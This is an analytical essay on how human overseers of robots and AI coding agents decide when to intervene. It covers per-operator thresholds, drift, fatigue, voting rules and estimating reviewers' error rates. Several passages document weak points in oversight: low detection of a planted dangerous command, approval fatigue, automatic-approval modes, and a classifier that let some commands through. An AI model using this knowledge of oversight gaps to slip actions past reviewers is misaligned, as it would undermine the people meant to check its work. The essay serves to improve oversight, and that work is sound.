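Now suppose the learning system assumes *c* = 0 for everyone. Jon stays silent 84% of the time, so the system solves 1 − Φ(gain) = 0.84 and gets a gain of −1. Because it treats Jon's tolerance as approval, it estimates that the robot's action is one unit better than the human's, when it is actually one unit worse.

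Setting *c* to the average, 1, works in this situation if Mara and Jon watch the robot equally often. Together they are silent half the time, and the system correctly infers a gain of 1. But suppose Mara supervises the robot when it loads cups and Jon when it loads plates, and the true gain is 1 for both. The system infers a gain of 2 for cups and 0 for plates, so it changes how the robot handles cups but not plates.

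Even with equal shares, using the average constant underestimates the gain for more serious errors. At a true gain of 3, Mara almost always takes over and Jon does so 84% of the time, for a combined rate of 92%. With the average constant, *c* = 1, that rate implies a gain of only 2.4.

Mara's silence is also better evidence than Jon's. To see this, compare situations with a gain of 0 and a gain of 1:

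| | Chance at gain 0 | Chance at gain 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara stays silent | 0.50 | 0.16 | 3.2 to 1 for gain 0 |
| Jon stays silent | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.2 to 1 for gain 0 |
| Mara takes over | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.7 to 1 for gain 1 |
| Jon takes over | 0.02 | 0.16 | 7.0 to 1 for gain 1 |

Jon's silence gives almost no information about which situation the robot is in, but his takeover gives a lot. A system that weights every overseer's silence equally will learn too much from Jon's and too little from the other overseer's.

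MILE's training makes this worse by scoring every step as if it were a separate observation. Jon doesn't reconsider from scratch 30 times a second, so one second of his silence is closer to one observation than to 30. A long silence from a lenient operator can therefore look like very strong evidence.

### A separate constant for each overseer

The obvious repair is to give each overseer *j* her own constant:

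chance of takeover = Φ(gain − *c*ⱼ)

With *c* = 2 for Jon, his silence 84% of the time implies the correct gain of 1. Partial pooling would pull an operator's constant toward the group average when she has few records. Without it, someone who stayed silent throughout her first shift would get an infinitely high threshold.

The log would have to show who was watching at every step, including steps where no one intervened. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* records only whether a human or the robot acted. Putting the overseers' constants on one scale would also require cases that they share. Without shared cases, Jon's corrective actions still give MILE some information about the gain, but only where he took over.

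Overseers rarely judge the same cases in live supervision, because a takeover changes the rest of the run, but they can with recordings. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each run ended when the participant stepped in. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience of robots, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. A model with one constant for everyone would equate the experienced group's longer silences with a better opinion of the robot.

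The difference between the groups is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The most experienced group had only five participants, and the degrees of freedom imply that the test treated each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. The design is still a good way to collect the data needed to estimate separate constants.

No published study appears to have tested separate constants with partial pooling in a system that learns from takeovers. Recent methods deal with imperfect operators in other ways:

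- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, keep RLIF's penalty but estimate the whole range of outcomes that may follow an action, not just the average. The robot then favours actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. This handles inconsistent timing without estimating anyone's delay, and it raised task success by 22% over RLIF. In a mixed pool, it would probably push the robot toward what the strictest operators accept. If half the operators would stop an action, the average penalty is 0.5, but the worst outcomes carry the full penalty of 1.
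- Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, have the robot imitate humans closely in situations where their actions are consistent, and rely more on its own experience elsewhere. The adjustment depends on the situation and not on the person. Two operators with different but steady habits could therefore look like one unsteady operator.
- Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives a small bonus to steps under human control and keeps that bonus from spreading to the steps that led to the takeover. Silent steps get no bonus or penalty, so their value depends on whether the task eventually succeeds. On the task of putting a bottle into a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, while a method without the bonus never completed the task.
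- *UniIntervene++* trains a separate agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a human as a backup for safety. *AutoIntervene* automates the return of control once the robot is back in situations that its demonstrations cover. Automation can make the timing more uniform, but someone still has to choose the standard behind it.

The fleet system stops using corrections after its HG-DAgger stage. Operators only label each finished run as a success or a failure, and the robots imitate parts of successful runs that resemble the moments before a failure. With 96 robots, this raised success at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. An operator's strictness can still affect which runs count as successes, but it matters less here than in deciding when to take over, because operators judge only the finished run.

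### Four reasons for silence

A separate threshold constant for each operator accounts for only one reason she might not step in. She may approve of what the robot is doing, or she may see a problem but consider it too small to justify a takeover. She may also not be looking, or be about to act but slow to do so.

An inattentive operator can be silent as often as an attentive one with a high threshold. Suppose one operator has *c* = 0 but watches only half the time. At a gain of 1, she would take over in 84% of cases if she always watched, so she takes over in 42% and is silent in 58%. An operator who always watches and has *c* = 1.2 is silent just as often. At a gain of 4, however, the inattentive operator still misses half the cases, while the attentive one misses about 0.3%.

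Obvious failures are the best cases for testing whether somebody is watching, although they reveal little about an attentive operator's exact threshold. A developer can insert a few into simulated or recorded runs. For coding agents, the developer can at least set aside the approvals that the log marks as automatic, because they don't show that anybody looked at the action.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* models an expert who is slow to intervene. The expert adds up the robot's errors over a recent window of steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold *α*. Suppose a car drifts with an error of 0.1 at each step, and the window covers about 30 steps. An expert with *α* = 1 takes over after about ten steps, and one with *α* = 2 after about twenty. An expert with *α* = 4 never takes over, because the errors in the window never total more than about 3. A system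 that treated silence as approval would count about ten bad steps as approved by the first expert and about twenty by the second.

The researchers saw several kinds of delay when a human expert supervised simulated cars. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time. Sometimes the expert noticed a slow mistake but waited to see if the car would recover, and sometimes the takeover came too late to prevent a crash. After each takeover, the researchers asked the expert to rate the delay on a four-point scale, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had already happened or was unavoidable).

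These answers determine which stretches of driving the method can compare. If a takeover happened at level 2, the stretch before it must have been worse than a silent stretch recorded at level 2 or lower. The method can't conclude this about a silent stretch at level 3, because the expert might have tolerated something just as bad. The same rule could apply to people with known thresholds. Jon's takeover shows that a case was worse than one Mara allowed, but the reverse doesn't hold.

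On a simulated motorway, 34% of runs with this method ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Part of the improvement came from extra runs without supervision, and the figure was 50% when those were left out. It rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the expert's answers with the thresholds they had told the expert to aim for, so accurate answers mattered.

In a separate test with a simulated humanoid, they trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of takeovers. The average reward was 4,165 when the takeovers came after short delays and 3,343 when they came after long ones, so the late takeovers were worse training examples.

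The scale still doesn't show why a takeover was late. In the model, a distracted expert and a patient expert who watches closely would both have a high *α*, and both could report level 3 after the same near-crash. The developer might want to remind only the distracted expert to pay attention.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that operators respond to the robot's progress over time. They compared moments with and without takeovers, using a value estimate from a robot trained to do the tasks well. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same in both, but participants tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost progress. The operator may therefore have already been losing patience during the silent steps just before a takeover.

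A model based on recent progress predicted 61% of the interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the current action. But only 17.5% of the interventions the progress model predicted actually happened. Random guessing at the human intervention rate scored 8% on both measures. The progress model used the same settings for all eight participants, so differences in their patience may explain some of its errors, though the study doesn't show how many.

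A takeover is also weak evidence that the robot's action was wrong. Across the eight participants, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 52 to 70% of corrections. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal than at the start. These figures depend on the accuracy of the value estimate, and a takeover can help overall even if some of its actions don't. Still, with *c* = 2, MILE's formula would give only a 2% chance of a takeover when the gain is zero. The participants must often have overrated their own actions or responded to something else, such as the lack of progress.

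### What a takeover hides

When an overseer stays silent and the robot drops a cup, the developer can see that the overseer should have stepped in. But after a takeover, nobody can see whether the robot would have recovered without help. These missing outcomes also distort what the developer learns from the overseer's silences.

Suppose a robot wobbles 100 times while holding a cup. Without intervention, it would recover 60 times and drop the cup 40 times. An operator takes over in 30 of the 40 wobbles that would end in a drop and in 10 of the 60 that wouldn't. The robot recovers in 50 of the 60 wobbles she leaves alone, so the recorded recovery rate is 83%, although the true rate is 60%. The record also doesn't show which 10 of her 40 takeovers were unnecessary.

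An operator's strictness determines how much the developer can learn from her runs. If she takes over at every wobble, the developer can't tell whether the robot would have recovered, and so can't tell whether she is too strict. An operator who never takes over lets the developer see the true recovery rate of 60%, but the robot drops 40 cups.

In the landing simulations, an unnecessary emergency stop ended the run and hid everything that would have followed. If the overseer instead misses 80% of the occasions that call for an intervention, the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.2, but the robot still experiences the rest of the run. RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time when the overseer missed 99% of the steps that called for an intervention, but its success fell to 61% when the chance of an unnecessary stop reached 99% per run. These error rates aren't exactly comparable, because one is per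 step and the other is per run. A takeover that later returns control to the robot hides less than an emergency stop does.

A simulator can recover some of the missing outcomes. Jiang and colleagues continued the tunnel runs after the participants had stepped in, and compared the area the robot explored with and without the intervention. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used an approximate version of this comparison for another exploring robot, matching moments that led to an intervention with similar moments when the robot continued alone. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

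That average suggests that the interventions helped overall, but it can't show whether any particular one was necessary. It also depends on how well the moments were matched. If operators stepped in because they noticed an obstacle that the matching ignored, the moments without an intervention would have been easier, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Restoring the exact moment in a simulator avoids this problem if the simulated robot behaves like the real one. On a physical robot, a developer could let the robot continue despite the operator's attempt to take over at some randomly chosen moments, but only where a failure would do little harm.

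## Thresholds that shift within one person

An overseer's threshold can vary with the time of day and the kind of decision, though the models so far give each overseer a single threshold. A programmer may refuse a risky command at nine in the morning and approve the same command at five in the afternoon. She may also read plans closely but approve commands out of habit. An analyst who assumes her threshold is fixed can mistake these shifts for poor judgement or for a change in the AI system.

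Suppose Mara tells bad cases from acceptable ones equally well all day, with a *d′* of 2. In the morning her cut-off is 0, so she intervenes on 98% of bad cases and 50% of acceptable ones. By the afternoon her cut-off has risen to 2, and the rates are 50% and 2%. If she sees similar cases in both halves of the day, her pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which correspond to a *d′* of only 1.28. An analyst who ignored the time of day would wrongly conclude that she needed training.

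### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide unwanted variation in judgements into parts. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements, which for overseers means a difference in strictness. Pattern noise comes from how a person reacts to particular cases. For example, Mara may be stricter than Jon about deleted files but more lenient about network access. Occasion noise is the variation that remains when the same person judges the same case at different times. (The book counts occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. Here "pattern noise" means only the stable part.)

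In the threshold model, overseer *j*'s threshold for case *i* on occasion *k* becomes

*t*ⱼ + *p*ᵢⱼ + *o*ᵢⱼₖ

where *t*ⱼ is her usual threshold, *p*ᵢⱼ is her stable reaction to the case and *o*ᵢⱼₖ is the effect of the moment. When each overseer judges each case once, both *p* and *o* fall into the remainder of generalizability theory.

Repeated judgements separate occasion noise from pattern noise. When Mara scores a case twice and the analyst subtracts one score from the other, the quality of the case, her severity and her stable reaction to it cancel. This leaves only the two occasion effects, so the variance of the differences is twice the occasion variance. In the earlier example, the remainder had a variance of 1.5. If the differences between repeated scores had a variance of 2.0, occasion noise would account for 1.0 of the remainder and pattern noise for 0.5.

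The split affects whom the developer should ask for a second score. With one score per case, the error variance in that example is 2.0, including 0.5 from strictness. A second score from Mara would reduce it to 1.5, because averaging halves the variance from her occasion noise but doesn't reduce the variance from her strictness or her stable reactions. A second score from Jon would reduce it to 1.0. This assumes that Mara doesn't remember her first score. If she does, her scores will agree more closely than they should, and the analyst will underestimate her occasion noise.

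### Models of rater drift

Drift is a gradual change in a rater's severity, and unlike occasion noise, it doesn't average out over many sessions. Psychometricians model it by letting severity depend on time. The most flexible version estimates a separate severity for each period, so 20 overseers over 12 weeks would need 240 thresholds instead of 20. A straight-line version gives each overseer a starting threshold and a rate of change, which takes only 40 numbers but can't represent someone who becomes strict after a training session and then relaxes. In a compromise between the two, each week's threshold equals the previous week's plus a random step, so each week's estimate also uses data from neighbouring weeks.

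In *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, Hung and Wang (2012) modelled how the severity of five managers changed as they assessed 238 workers on four occasions. The managers' severity followed no predictable pattern over time, but one manager was the most severe on all four occasions. Anyone who assigned each manager a single severity would have identified the harshest one but misjudged how harsh the others were on a given occasion.

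That comparison assumes that the managers' departments had equally good workers. Measuring drift in one manager's leniency similarly requires assuming that the workers stayed equally good over time, because a rise in scores could come from better workers or from greater leniency. This problem arises more often with overseers of AI systems, because developers update the systems every few weeks.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

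Claude Code users intervene far more often on some kinds of decisions than on others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company published these figures in August 2026 to argue for auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

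If badness didn't vary among commands or among plans, rejection rates of 3% for commands and 39% for plans would mean that badness minus threshold is 3.0 logits higher for plans. Users may apply a much lower threshold to plans, but plans may also contain more to object to, since a plan can be wrong about what the user wants, while most commands are routine. The rates don't show how much each explanation contributes, because users judge different cases in the two settings. A developer could find out by showing the same flawed step to some users in a plan and to others in a permission prompt.

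The approval rate has also risen. In March, Anthropic reported a rate of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the company counted prompts the same way both times, rejections fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

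The figures omit many decisions that users have delegated. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users who would have approved nearly everything may therefore contribute fewer prompts than cautious users do.

### A planted command after fifty prompts

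Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

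Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

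Each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the study can't measure any individual's threshold or skill. For the group, it gives hit rates but not false-alarm rates. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, the fall in hit rate from 17% to 5% would mean that *d′* dropped from 0.93 to 0.24, a large loss of skill. If the false-alarm rate had also fallen, from 3% to 0.5%, *d′* would have stayed at 0.93 and only the threshold would have moved.

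Since the command was clearly dangerous, the most likely explanation for most approvals is inattention rather than a high threshold. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work.

The fall during sessions could also come from differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and block 25% of dangerous commands throughout a session, while the other 40% hurry and block 5%. Together they block 17%. If only the hurried testers get through more than 50 prompts, the rate after that point is 5%, even though each tester's own rate has stayed the same.

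Placing the dangerous command at a random point in the session would help, but some testers might still finish before reaching a late placement. A fair comparison of early and late placements would include only testers whose sessions were long enough for both. Without that comparison, the study is strong evidence that people in such a test rarely stop a dangerous command, but weaker evidence that the same person becomes less likely to stop one as the session goes on.

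### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Experience changes how people oversee an agent as well as how often they object. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

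Experienced users look more lenient than new users when judged by their approvals, but stricter when judged by their interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

A single strictness score would depend on what the analyst counts. Suppose a new user answers 100 permission prompts over 20 turns, refuses three and interrupts once. She has intervened at 4 of 120 opportunities, or 3.3%. Later she approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns, or 1.8 times per 20 turns on average. Her rate has risen to 9% if the analyst counts only turns, but fallen to 1.5% if the analyst also counts the 100 automatic approvals as decisions not to intervene.

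Many of the interruptions weren't objections either. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by reason, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Training an agent to avoid all interruptions would therefore penalise it for some good work.

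The study also compares groups of users rather than following individuals. It included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users toward approving each action.

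Inside the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement could explain the fall, but so could a rise in employees' thresholds for intervening. To separate the two, the company could have shown employees the same recorded sessions in August and December. Since the recordings would be identical, any change in verdicts would have to come from the employees.

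### Watching the same failure five times

In a small robotics study, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions differed between viewings by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 (over 3.3 seconds).

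The effect of a difference in timing depends on how fast the situation gets worse. If badness rises by one unit per second, a difference of a third of a second is equivalent to a threshold difference of only a third of a unit, but 3.3 seconds is equivalent to 3.3 units, enough to move the chance of an intervention from 50% to 96%. Timing also determines which of the robot's actions a method such as RLIF penalises.

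The experiment isolates occasion noise well, because the person and the video stay the same. But the operators may have learned to anticipate each failure. And since every video ended in failure, the results don't show how consistently the operators would have left a successful robot alone.

GAINS, the method that Zhang and colleagues built in response, treats each intervention as partly random. From the same situation, the operator might take over now, take over later or stay silent, and each possibility leads to a different total reward. The method learns the distribution of those totals:

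*p*(*Z* | *s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*ξ* | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*Z* | *s*, *a*, *ξ*)

*Z* is the total future reward after action *a* in situation *s*, and *ξ* is one possible sequence of future interventions. The sum weights each sequence by its probability.

For example, suppose pushing a box quickly earns 10 if the operator lets the robot finish and −1 if she stops it, with equal probability, for an average of 4.5. Pushing it slowly always earns 4. A method that compares averages would push quickly. While exploring, GAINS compares the lower parts of the distributions, so it would push slowly. On a simulated task of arranging boxes, removing this cautious choice lowered the success rate by 13.4%. Trained programs supplied the corrective actions in the simulations, but people decided when to intervene, so the timing errors were human.

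One operator who wavers between two thresholds can produce the same distribution of rewards as two operators who each keep to one. That distribution is enough to train a cautious robot, but the developer can't tell from it whether the operators need clearer instructions, more rest or separate thresholds.

### Changing one's mind about an answer

People who rate chatbot answers also contradict themselves, though how often varies between studies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied which answers people preferred to their own past questions, when only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of pairs. This rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly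 better".

The researchers tested their model only on the "much better" judgements, which is sensible, but the difference between 74% and 59% is uncertain. Even if all 75 judgements were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to 37 points. The judgements came from only ten people, so they are probably less informative than 75 independent ones.

Inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict the recorded choices. Suppose a person has a stable preference in each pair and reports it with probability *q* each time. Two reports agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives *q* = 0.8. A model that predicted everyone's stable preferences perfectly would then match only 80% of their recorded choices. For the "much better" judgements, the limit would be about 85%. The researchers' model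 reached 72.8% on those judgements, so a good part of its remaining error may come from people's inconsistency rather than the model.

The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were steadier. They compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Yet the average correlation between different annotators' overall ratings was only 0.47. A constant difference in strictness doesn't lower a correlation, so pattern noise may account for much of this disagreement. Agreement within one point and correlation aren't directly comparable, though, and a one-point shift can still turn a pass into a flag.

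Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores differed by that much in 36% of pairs, though the requests in a pair were similar, not identical. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

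This inconsistency shifted the average harm rating. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent annotators tend to be more lenient, but leave open whether removing them would produce better reward models.

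The limits of the scale could create part of that pattern. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so she will appear both strict and consistent. If most of the requests are fairly harmful, lenient annotators will use more of the scale and have more chances to be inconsistent. Removing them would then make the pool stricter without necessarily making it more careful. Repeating borderline requests would be a better test, because strict and lenient annotators would both have room to change their ratings.

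### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Fatigue and distress could also affect many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Nobody has tested this. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers.

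Having raters compare two answers protects the data from their general harshness, but not from strain, because strain would change which answer they prefer. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating answer. The overall chance of choosing that answer then rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15), for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not reduce this bias.

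On the logit scale, that shift gives the validating answer an extra reward of 0.12. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer over the other by e^(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With *λ* = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured the share of strained raters or the size of the shift.

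The central prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records of individual raters over time, which companies rarely publish. The proposal's pilot would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of an open model. It could show whether the style differs between versions, but not whether strained raters caused any difference. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

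### What to log to detect drift

A log used to detect drift needs to record the overseer's identity, the time of each decision and the position of each prompt in the session. Both time and position are needed because one programmer may answer 50 prompts in twenty minutes and another over a whole day. If approvals rise with the number of prompts, habit is a likely cause, whereas a rise with hours worked suggests fatigue. Records of breaks, workload and earlier assignments help separate these explanations, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets usually omit them. The time taken to answer each prompt is also useful, since someone who approves a long command in half a second probably hasn't read it.

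For coding agents, the log should also record what kind of decision the user made and which permission mode was on. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode. The tool returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts users then see come from sessions in which the classifier has already blocked several actions. Users could therefore refuse much more often after the switch, even if their thresholds stayed the same.

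Repeated cases are the most informative addition. A developer can choose two recorded cases, X and Y, and show X early and Y late to a random half of the overseers, and the reverse to the other half. From early to late, the logit of an intervention changes by the drift plus the amount by which Y is worse than X in the first group, and by the drift minus that amount in the second. Averaging the two changes leaves only the drift. Showing some cases twice to the same person, days apart, also measures occasion noise. But repeats don't reveal a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency.

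The cases should include harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, so that the developer can tell a rising cut-off from falling skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 17% to 5%, the developer needs about 100 dangerous prompts early in sessions and 100 late. This is easy to arrange across a large pool of overseers, but not for one person. Someone who saw 200 planted dangerous prompts would learn that dangerous commands were common, and would have good reason to become stricter than she is in ordinary work.

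## Combining several verdicts on the same case

When overseers disagree about a case, the developer still has to decide whether to block the action, or how to label it in the training data. Developers usually count votes, which gives an overseer who objects to almost half of what she sees the same weight as one who rarely objects.

### Any one, a majority or all

The developer can intervene if at least one overseer would, if more than half would, or only if all would. Each rule gives the panel a threshold, the badness at which it has a 50% chance of intervening. This threshold also depends on who is on duty. The table compares two shifts of three overseers who decide independently. On the second shift, another lenient overseer replaces the strict one.

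| Rule | Panel threshold when members have −1, 0 and 1 | Panel threshold when members have 0, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | −1.60 | −0.77 |
| Majority | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| All | 1.60 | 2.10 |

Under majority rule, the first shift would intervene 50% of the time on a case with a badness of 0, and the second shift 27%. An AI system that behaved identically on both shifts would seem to improve when the roster changed.

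A panel's threshold also depends on its size. If every overseer has a threshold of 0, the any-one rule gives a panel of three a threshold of −1.35 and a panel of ten a threshold of −2.63. A company that adds reviewers under this rule becomes stricter, even if no one decided that it should. The unanimity rule raises the threshold by the same amounts, which makes larger panels more lenient. Majority rule keeps it at 0 for any odd-sized panel.

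### What each verdict is worth

A better rule uses each overseer's record. By Bayes' rule, a verdict multiplies the odds that a case is bad by how many times more often that verdict occurs on bad cases than on acceptable ones:

an intervention multiplies the odds by (hit rate) / (false-alarm rate)

silence multiplies the odds by (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Take a system whose actions are bad 10% of the time, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A strict overseer has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Her intervention multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the probability that the case is bad from 10% to only 21%. The same calculation for her silence, and for a lenient colleague, gives these results:

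| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance the case is bad after an intervention | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overseer | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Lenient overseer | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

The two overseers are equally skilled (*d′* is 1.9 for both) and differ only in their cut-offs. The strict overseer not intervening is strong evidence that a case is acceptable, and the lenient one intervening is strong evidence that it is bad, but counting their votes equally discards this information.

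If the overseers' errors are independent, the developer can multiply the ratios. The chance that a case is bad is then 76% when both intervene and 0.4% when neither does. When only one intervenes, whichever it is, the two ratios happen to cancel and the chance goes back to 10%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. The strict overseer's intervention adds 0.9 to the log-odds and her silence subtracts 2.5. For the lenient overseer, the figures are 2.5 and 0.9. Each overseer therefore needs two weights, one for intervention and one for silence. Because most cases are acceptable, the strict overseer is right about only 64% of cases and the lenient one about 92%. A single weight based on accuracy would therefore give too little weight to the strict overseer's silence, which is the most reassuring verdict either of them can give.

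The developer can also use the odds to choose a simple rule for a panel. If a miss does seven times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should intervene whenever the chance that a case is bad exceeds one in eight, or 12.5%. With three overseers like the lenient one, the chance is 19% when only one intervenes, so the developer should act on any single intervention. With three like the strict one, the chance is only 5% when two intervene and one stays silent, so the developer should wait for all three.

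*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which majority vote gives the same answer as the best possible rule, counting both kinds of error equally. For an odd number of equally reliable annotators who are as likely to err on bad cases as on acceptable ones, the two match only if the annotators' error rate is below the share of the rarer class. If 10% of cases are bad, each overseer must be wrong less than 10% of the time for majority vote to match the best rule. With an error rate of 20%, a two-to-one vote for intervention leaves only a 31% chance that the case is bad. Adding overseers doesn't relax the condition, because an odd-sized group can still split by a single vote.

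### Estimating the records without an answer key

These calculations need hit and false-alarm rates, which a developer can measure on anchor cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate them when nobody knows the right answers. The paper deals with medical records, and in its data five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses these data.

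The method alternates between estimating each overseer's record from the current labels and using those records to revise the labels. Suppose Mara, Jon and a third overseer, Ruth, all judge the same 1,000 actions. Mara is strict, Jon is lenient and Ruth is in between. The first labels come from a majority vote, with 145 actions labeled bad and 855 acceptable.

The analyst treats those labels as correct and counts each person's hits and false alarms. Jon intervened on 80 of the 145 "bad" actions and 25 of the 855 "acceptable" ones, so his hit rate is 55% and his false-alarm rate is 2.9%. Mara's rates are 97% and 37%, and Ruth's are 81% and 6.2%.

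The analyst then applies the odds formula to every action. For the 28 on which Mara and Jon intervened but Ruth didn't, the starting odds are 145/855, or 0.17. Mara's intervention multiplies them by 2.6, Jon's by 18.9 and Ruth's silence by 0.21, which gives odds of 1.7 and a probability of 63%. In the next round, each of these actions counts as 0.63 of a bad case and 0.37 of an acceptable one. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing:

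| Who intervened | Actions | Majority label | Chance bad after one round | Chance bad at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47 | Bad | 99% | 96% |
| Mara and Jon | 28 | Bad | 63% | 42% |
| Mara and Ruth | 65 | Bad | 73% | 47% |
| Jon and Ruth | 5 | Bad | 69% | 46% |
| Mara only | 315 | Acceptable | 4% | 3% |
| Jon only | 25 | Acceptable | 3% | 2% |
| Ruth only | 53 | Acceptable | 5% | 3% |
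| Nobody | 462 | Acceptable | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The counts in this example come from known rates. Mara flags 95% of bad actions and 40% of good ones, Jon flags 60% and 5%, and Ruth flags 80% and 10%. Ten percent of actions are bad, and the overseers' errors are independent. The final estimates are within one percentage point of all these values. Majority vote labeled 145 actions as bad, but only about 100 were.

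Better probabilities don't always change the decision. With the same one-in-eight limit as above, the developer would block exactly the actions the majority would have blocked. The probabilities matter more in training, where the 98 actions with split majorities would enter the data as 46% likely to be bad, on average, instead of as certain failures.

The method sorts actions into two groups but can't tell which group is the bad one. The verdicts would be the same if 90% of actions were bad and Mara intervened on 40% of the bad ones and 95% of the acceptable ones. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry in related models and deals with it by starting from the majority vote, which works if most annotators are better than chance.

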